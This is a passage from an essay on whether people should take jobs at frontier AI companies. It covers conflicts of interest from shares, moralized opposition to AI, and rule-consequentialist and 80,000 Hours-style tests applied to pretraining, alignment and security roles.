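A commenter named Adam thought this missed the most basic precaution, which is that someone who helps decide how Claude should behave shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if he concludes that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that he had a real conflict of interest and that refusing the shares would do a lot to remove it. But he didn't want to turn down so much money casually. He could give some of it away, and he also valued the security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and the help it could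 give his family. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and reconsider once he knew the job better.

He was unusually candid in admitting that some of these reasons were not altruistic. But he was judging a rule that would cost him money, and the research on physicians gives reason to be wary of exactly this kind of decision.

He also noted that if only safety staff gave up their shares, they would earn far less than colleagues who make the models stronger, and good researchers might choose capabilities work instead. Companies could avoid this by paying safety staff the same amount in cash, and employees can ask them to do so.

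Another commenter suggested that colleagues may listen more to someone who says that slowing down will hurt her shares as well as theirs. But the public is more likely to trust someone who owns no shares, because many people already suspect that warnings about superintelligence are a form of advertising.

### Do opponents stop counting?

Critics of the companies have stakes too. A campaigner's friends, reputation and salary may depend on her opposition, and someone who resigned publicly would find it painful to conclude that she should have stayed. Bengio now runs a nonprofit that needs to recruit the people he is urging to leave. In the lawsuit experiments, both sides were biased. One difference is that many critics with technical skills would earn more if they changed their minds.

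Critics may also refuse to weigh a question at all if they see it as moral. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on moral seduction, studied taboo trade-offs, in which people set something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who could either pay for a transplant to save a boy's life or spend the million dollars on other hospital needs. Participants condemned him if he kept the money, but they also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought rather than at once. When he instead had to choose between two dying children, which Tetlock called a tragic trade-off, participants thought better of him if he took a long time to decide.

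A job at an AI company can be described in two ways. If an engineer is weighing her salary against everyone's survival, even hesitating looks corrupt, and Geoffrey Miller's advice to stop overthinking makes sense. If she is comparing the lives her research might save with those it might endanger, a quick answer looks careless. People on each side can choose the description that suits them. This may partly explain why Greg Colbourn suspected Carlsmith of straining to justify himself, since a long and careful essay looks bad to a reader who thinks the answer is obvious.

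The best recent evidence on AI comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper whose first author is the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello. The researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans on several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed a given use, and most opponents gave answers suggesting that no change in the consequences would alter their view. They still usually defended that view in practical terms. After 75 and 573 days, the researchers gave some participants a task that AI could help with. A one standard deviation increase in how strongly people had moralised AI was associated with a 42% drop in their use of it.

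So a practical argument against AI may sometimes hide a conviction that has nothing to do with results. That would be a problem for Miller's strategic argument, but not for someone who openly believes in a rule whatever the consequences. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, worries that such critics are withdrawing from the debate. Having granted that a rule-based rejection of AI could be reasonable, she asked in a later essay whether it is.

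The findings don't transfer easily to this dispute. Participants were judging uses of AI, not companies that may cause extinction, and saying that nothing would change your mind is different from refusing to change it when you see the evidence. Other research finds that people weigh consequences more. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), rules played the largest part in judgments of an AI primary school teacher, one of the two least acceptable uses in the study, but even there they made up only 30% of the reasoning. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites evidence that the public judges AI by its risks and benefits, and that the benefits count for more. Some of the firmest critics of AI companies also respond to argument. Remmelt, for example, conceded a point to Owen Cotton-Barratt that weakened his case against individual researchers.

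### What can protect her judgement?

Outside advice is valuable because an insider's approval is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of employees whose jobs do good say so, but 80% of those whose jobs do harm also say their jobs do good. If we initially thought a job was equally likely to do good or harm, an employee's approval should raise our estimate that it does good only to 54%. Approval from an outsider who approves of 80% of the good jobs and 30% of the harmful ones should raise it to 73%. An insider's statement that her own job does harm is stronger evidence, and should make us 80% sure she is right.

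But the adviser has to be independent. 80,000 Hours tells employees not to end up where everyone they talk to earns a living from the company's success. That can be difficult because financial ties to Anthropic extend well beyond its staff. Nonprofits are already preparing for its employees' donations. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was an early investor in Anthropic, though according to Pollard he and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder, and that another of the grant-maker's founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. An engineer should get at least one opinion from someone without these ties, preferably before saying which answer she hopes for.

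She could also write down in advance what would make her leave. The lawsuit experiments suggest doing this before she starts the job, while she is still reading the evidence without a side. Such conditions are hard to make precise. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, said in an interview that no particular level of AI capability would make him stop. He would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve, which he called a difficult political judgement. An employee would probably do better with conditions she can check, such as the company moving her to product work or shutting out independent evaluators. She should give a copy of them to a friend, because whoever makes a commitment can easily revise it, as Anthropic did when it loosened its own promise to stop.

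Giving up shares completely removes one conflict of interest, and outsiders can verify it. It doesn't remove the influence of colleagues, status and interesting work, and it may deprive charities of large donations. The case for it is stronger the more say a person has in what the company builds, and strongest for people whose judgement can stop a release.

A fixed rule against taking these jobs would leave less room for biased judgement, though an applicant could still persuade herself that a capabilities job was really a safety job. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how badly people judge. Suppose 100 people get offers, and 40 of the jobs would each do some good while the other 60 would each do as much harm. If everyone refuses, nothing is gained or lost. If people accept all 40 good jobs but also 45 of the harmful ones, they do more harm than good, and the rule would have been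 better. If they accept the 40 good jobs and only 15 of the harmful ones, the rule would have prevented a lot of good. For jobs training larger models, the proportions might be more like 10 good to 90 harmful. People who again accepted a quarter of the harmful jobs would take about 22 of them along with the 10 good ones, and would have done better to follow the rule.

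## Is there a sound position between a simple verdict and open-ended weighing?

People can misjudge their own job offers, so even someone who cares only about consequences may want to follow rules. Philosophers have developed this idea in two main ways, and neither requires an engineer to condemn every job at an AI company or to weigh each offer from scratch.

### Archangels and proles

In *Moral Conflicts*, R. M. Hare (1978) compares two imaginary beings. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he can instantly work out the best act in any situation. The prole can't reason about morality at all and has to follow principles he learned from others. Real people are a bit of both. Hare thinks we need the archangel's kind of reasoning to choose simple principles and to settle conflicts between them, but that we usually do better to follow those principles than to reason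 through each case from scratch.

Part of the reason is practical. Nobody could drive a car if they had to work out every movement of the wheel and brake from scratch. But Hare also worries that people "cook" their moral reasoning to suit their own interests. A liar easily persuades himself that his lie helps him a lot and hardly hurts anyone. An engineer with a large offer from OpenAI could fool herself in the same way, so she should settle her principles before any recruiter contacts her.

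She should choose a principle by looking at the cases she is likely to meet. Hare's example is seat belts. If they reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it makes sense to wear one, even though we can imagine a burning car in which the belt traps the driver. Suppose likewise that 95 of every 100 pretraining jobs do harm, the other 5 do good, and she can't tell which are which. A rule against all of them would make sense if the effects were all about the same size, but Hare also wants us to consider how large they are. If each good job did 20 times as much good as each bad one did harm, refusing all 100 would give up 100 units of good to avoid 95 of harm.

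Hare's principles allow exceptions. He imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards. He is sure he ought to lie, but he would still feel guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. A safety researcher who has made an exception for herself should probably feel some of that unease, which would remind her to keep checking whether the exception is still justified.

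Hare doesn't think philosophy can tell people how far to trust their own reasoning, because that depends on their abilities and character. People who overrate themselves may try to reason like his "archangel", an ideal thinker with no human weaknesses, and go wrong.

### Rules that decide what is right

Hare treats the principles we live by only as tools. If the engineer follows a good one and turns down a job in which she would have saved thousands of lives, she has acted sensibly, but an archangel would have taken the job. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives rules more authority. He defends rule consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected results if people generally accepted them. If those rules forbid the job, the engineer was right to refuse it.

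Hooker thinks this avoids a paradox. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You follow a good rule and tell the truth, and the only effect is to annoy her. A consequentialist who judges each act separately has to say you decided in the right way but did the wrong thing.

Rule consequentialists judge a rule by what would happen if nearly everyone accepted it. A rule against making AI more powerful until somebody can show it is safe would probably do well, since it is easy to teach and would end the AI race. It would probably do better than a rule against safety jobs. Some people will reject even the best rules, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) suggests assuming that about 90% of each new generation accepts them. Society then also needs rules for dealing with the other 10%. If some of those people are building dangerous AI, the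 best rules might well let others take jobs that restrain them.

The AI race is continuing, which raises the old objection that rule consequentialism makes people keep costly rules even when nobody else does and their sacrifice achieves nothing. According to Hooker, the philosopher Derek Parfit replied that the best rules would include one against making sacrifices that do no good. That rule wouldn't excuse most employees of AI companies, because in the invented example an average employee's refusal still lowers the risk slightly, even though the company will probably replace him.

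### Do firm rules turn back into weighing?

Critics say that rule consequentialism must either collapse into ordinary weighing or contradict itself. Card (2007) calls this a powerful dilemma in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*. Suppose the rule is to refuse every job at a frontier AI company. A security engineer might do good there, so we add an exception for security. Then we add one for alignment researchers at careful companies, and another for people who can't get the same access elsewhere. If we add every exception that improves the results, we will permit exactly the jobs that weighing would permit. If we stop adding them, we have to defend a rule that we know does harm in some cases.

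Hare accepts that rules of unlimited detail would require the same acts as weighing consequences, which is one reason the principles people live by have to be fairly simple. Defenders of rule consequentialism similarly reply that complicated rules are hard to teach, and that people can't trust one another if everyone is always ready to add exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two moral codes. The simpler one has a value of n once people accept it, minus 1 for the burden of teaching it. The more complicated one has a value of n + 5, minus 7 for teaching. The simpler code therefore has the higher net value, n − 1 compared with n − 2.

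The main risk of adding an exception for some AI jobs is probably that people will wrongly think it covers them. Someone might use an exception for safety work to justify applying for a capabilities job with "alignment" in its title, which is what Raemon suspected one OpenAI vacancy was. An exception for anyone who believes their company is the careful one would cover nearly everybody.

This answers the charge of collapse, but the simple rule will still sometimes do harm. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* cites Wiland's criticism that it is "rather arbitrary" to choose rules for their results and then ignore the results of particular acts. Hooker replies that one can accept rule consequentialism because it fits our moral convictions better than other theories do, without starting from a wish to produce the best results. That won't satisfy many effective altruists, who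 do start from that wish. Hare gives them a better reason to keep a rule, which is that people who think they have found an exception are often wrong.

Hooker also includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters, so nobody has to keep a promise if someone would die as a result. With AI, this rule could override all the others. An alignment researcher who lowers the risk of extinction by 3 in a million prevents 24,000 expected deaths, which seems to count as preventing a disaster. But a pretraining researcher who thinks his company makes the world safer can also claim to be preventing one.

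The philosopher Richard Arneson asked why a rule that gives way to a disaster shouldn't also give way to a near disaster. In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Woollard (2022) accepts that the boundary is vague, since people would struggle to learn a code with an exact threshold for every rule and situation. She also thinks that what counts as a disaster depends on the rule one would break. Saving one life justifies breaking a promise but not cutting off another person's legs. By the same reasoning, someone who would make AI more powerful needs a much stronger justification than someone who would protect it from thieves. But in the main example she discusses, the disaster is certain unless somebody breaks a rule, while an AI researcher has only a tiny chance of preventing one.

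### A hundred times as much good as harm

Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill turned similar ideas into practical advice in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017. By default, they advise against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good. They argue that people overlook hidden harms, such as damage to their character and their movement's reputation, and overestimate the benefits, especially when these look unusually large. People can also often find a similar job that does no harm. Even a convinced consequentialist should allow for being wrong about ethics, since only 23.6% of 931 philosophers in a survey accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

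Todd and MacAskill allow exceptions. If the benefits are clearly about 100 times as large as the harm, they plausibly outweigh other moral objections, though some people would set this threshold at 10 and others at 1,000. Below the threshold, an applicant should ask whether she would be using harm as a means to her end, whether the people she makes worse off have consented, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times as large may be enough.

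The engineer's safety role in the invented example removes three times as much risk as it adds. That ratio is far below 100 but within the range for side effects. Nobody has consented to the risk she adds, but Todd and MacAskill ask for consent only from people who end up worse off, and if her estimates are right, everyone ends up safer. They also advise much more caution when the benefits are uncertain, as hers are, so three to one is a thin margin.

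The guidance is much less favourable to someone who trains larger models and hopes to make up for it with donations. Todd and MacAskill estimated that giving $50,000 a year to highly effective charities saves about seven lives, and thought a banker who did this would do over 50 times as much good as the average finance job does harm. The average employee in the invented example adds about 5,800 expected deaths, even after allowing for replacement. At the same price per life, he would have to give about $41 million to save as many people, and over $4 billion to save 100 times as many.

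Todd and MacAskill also consider people who enter a harmful industry to improve it, for example by working on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions. They urge caution and outside advice, but think this may be acceptable if the benefits are large enough, especially in a position that doesn't directly harm the animals. The closest equivalent to such a position at an AI company is probably a security role.

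### The lawyer and the polluters

In September 2022 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for The New York Times, answered a lawyer considering a job at a firm that defended polluters. According to Lat in *Notice And Comment*, the lawyer wanted to pay off loans, admitted that this was selfish, and asked whether it was unforgivable. Appiah thought the job was permissible. He wrote that "representing a malefactor isn't, ipso facto, an act of malefaction", and doubted that a corporation would behave better if it didn't know what the law was.

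Appiah also mentioned earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. The lawyer could pay off the loans, help family, and later, as a partner, donate enough to fund three public-interest jobs. MacAskill (2013) had defended corporate law on similar grounds in a blog post. But *Contra Appiah Defending Defending Climate Villains*, a reply on the EA Forum, pointed out that 80,000 Hours now rejects this reasoning in most cases. Becoming a partner usually takes about ten years, and the harm accumulates in the meantime. The reply also expressed doubt that many people who put off giving for so long would eventually donate.

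Much of the dispute was about whether polluters have a right to a lawyer. Above the Law's *It's Fine To Represent Oil Companies As An Associate* answered that even if everyone deserves a lawyer, they don't deserve you in particular. The EA Forum reply added that polluters can afford plenty of other lawyers, and that each refusal slightly raises their costs, like a small tax on pollution. An AI company has an even weaker claim on anyone's help, since nobody thinks it has a right to research staff.

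Appiah's argument about knowing the law applies better to AI, since a company may behave more carefully if its safety researchers tell it what its models can do. But a commenter on the EA Forum reply noted that junior lawyers have little control over what they work on, so joining a large firm often means working for its worst clients. 80,000 Hours has heard that some AI companies similarly suggested that applicants for safety roles try out for other roles instead.

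### Drawing a line by role or by company

The most common compromise is a presumption against capabilities work, with exceptions for safety and security. 80,000 Hours takes roughly this position in its career review. The rule is simple enough to remember, but some jobs are hard to classify. The charity thinks an operations job, for example, may do good if it helps a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company. The rule will work better if someone other than the applicant classifies the job.

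In *Moral Decision-Making for a Job Search*, Schultz proposes a more cautious test. He would condemn a legal job outright only if it harms people, requires intentional deception and plays a key role in a troubling industry. Pretraining work plausibly harms people by exposing them to risk, and it certainly plays a key role, but most of it doesn't require anyone to lie. Schultz's test therefore doesn't clearly rule it out, which suggests that deception is the wrong thing to look for when companies openly admit the danger. His view on changing a company from inside is more useful. He thinks it is realistic mainly for people in senior jobs, and that anyone who finds they can't achieve enough has to leave.

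Some people instead refuse to work for one company until it proves that it has reformed, much as Raemon wanted 80,000 Hours to treat OpenAI. An engineer with offers from other companies loses little by refusing, and the company has a reason to improve if it knows what she wants. The proof should be something a careless company is unlikely to give. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a company has reformed. If 90% of reformed companies would announce a new safety team, but so would 80% of unreformed ones, an announcement should raise our estimate only to 33%. If 60% of reformed companies would agree to let outsiders block a release, but only 5% of unreformed ones would, that agreement should raise it to 84%.

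This position has a drawback, because someone who refuses only the worst company may make the others look more respectable than they are.

### Joining on stated conditions

In *Debate* (August 2024), two LessWrong users, Ben and Lawrence, argued about whether it is ethical to work at companies that advance AI capabilities. They took sides at random and had less than two hours, so the arguments don't necessarily reflect their own opinions.

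Ben defended such jobs, though he granted that the companies risked causing extinction or a permanent dictatorship. He accepted four reasons for joining:

- **A concrete plan.** The employee can explain how her work would prevent the catastrophe. Ben thought even a 10% chance of success would be enough.
- **A dramatic exit.** She rises through the ranks, then resigns publicly when the company does something unusually corrupt.
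- **A loud warning.** She is senior enough for the public to listen when she tells it about the danger.
- **Power.** She wants someone who opposes the project to have influence over it. Ben was reluctant to endorse this, and thought such people should supply less than 5% of a project's resources.

He could even imagine supporting a new AI company worth tens of billions of dollars if one of its leaders regularly shouted on prominent platforms that its technology would kill everyone and that the public had to shut it down. Lawrence replied that there were no examples of this, because nobody could build such a company while saying such things.

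Lawrence's reply looks weaker now, because Evan Hubinger has warned publicly about extinction and still works at Anthropic, and investors bought the company's shares despite Dario Amodei's warnings. But the insider Ben describes would demand a complete shutdown, which Amodei opposes.

Lawrence mostly accepted Ben's reasons in principle, but guessed that they applied to fewer than ten of the thousands of people who had joined AI companies citing safety. He would make an exception for a researcher who needs a company's unreleased models or computing power, has real academic freedom, and can resist both money and peer pressure. But he thought almost nobody met all these conditions, partly because companies tend to hire agreeable people.

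They also disagreed about whether an employee could bind herself. Ben suggested that she publish her red lines before joining and meet three trusted friends every quarter, promising to quit if two of them told her to. If a company refused to hire her on those terms, he would take that as a sign that nobody could work there ethically. Lawrence thought that few people make such explicit commitments and that many of those who do would break them.

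Ben guessed that AI companies employed about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and doubted that independent organisations could absorb them. He thought most would have to take ordinary jobs at technology or trading companies. Lawrence thought there was plenty of useful work outside AI companies, and noted that METR had trouble hiring.

A commenter complained that both had ignored what would happen if careful people stayed away and a less careful company took the lead. Ben replied that nobody should cite safety as a reason to help such a project unless they have a specific plan for preventing it from causing extinction. This is a good way to stop Hooker's rule about disasters from excusing everything. The pretraining researcher would have to explain how his company makes the world safer instead of relying on a general belief that it does. But Ben's rule may exclude useful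 research too, since people often start work on a hard problem before they know how to solve it.

Another commenter thought the answer depended on how closely safety and capabilities research are connected. If progress on one requires progress on the other, shaming capabilities researchers would leave the work to people who don't care about safety.

### Three jobs compared

The table shows what each position implies for three jobs: pretraining at the least careful company, alignment research at the most careful one, and security work at either. "Allowed" means only that the position doesn't forbid the job, since the engineer may still have a better offer. In the row on refusing one company, the company refused is the least careful one.

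| Position | Pretraining | Alignment research | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple verdict | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Open-ended weighing | Almost certainly harmful | Depends on the research and her other offers | Probably good |
| Todd and MacAskill's test | Forbidden | Allowed if she is confident that everyone ends up safer | Probably allowed |
| Presumption against capabilities work | Forbidden | Allowed if it really is safety work | Allowed |
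| Refusing one company | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed only at the other company |
| Stated conditions | Forbidden, unless she can warn the public loudly | Allowed with a concrete plan, public red lines and friends who can make her quit | Allowed on the same conditions |

Pretraining work at the least careful company fails almost every moral test. Both the firm rules and the rough calculations of consequences count against it, so an engineer can turn it down without first deciding which moral theory is true.

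The positions differ more on alignment research. Suppose everyone agreed that an alignment researcher removes three times as much risk as she adds and has no better offer. Open-ended weighing and the presumption against capabilities work would then both allow the job. If people who hold these positions disagree about such a job in practice, they probably disagree about facts, such as whether alignment research works, how much it speeds up the company, and what she could do elsewhere.

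People who follow Todd and MacAskill might still disagree, because they can choose different thresholds. Someone who thinks benefits must be at least 100 times the harm, even when the harm is a side effect, will reject some jobs that someone who accepts three to one will take. They may agree completely about the risks and differ only in their values.

The simple verdict also stays the same if it rests on the belief that nobody may help a company that gambles with people's lives, even by protecting those people. Geoffrey Miller's strategic argument, by contrast, depends on the factual question of whether stigma works.

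For security jobs, the main factual questions are how likely thieves are to steal a model, what they would do with it, and how much the company's lead adds to the race. Someone who refuses to protect OpenAI's models may think refusing will make the company reform, which is a factual claim. Or she may think a company that breaks its promises doesn't deserve her help, even if her help would make the public safer.

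The presumption against capabilities work is the soundest of these compromises for someone who accepts that making everyone safer can justify adding a little to the danger. It is simpler than Todd and MacAskill's test and harder to bend than open-ended weighing, and it allows a security job that protects the public. Its main weakness is that a safety job can gradually turn into capabilities work. Ben's friends could help by telling her to quit if that happened, even if her title hadn't changed.
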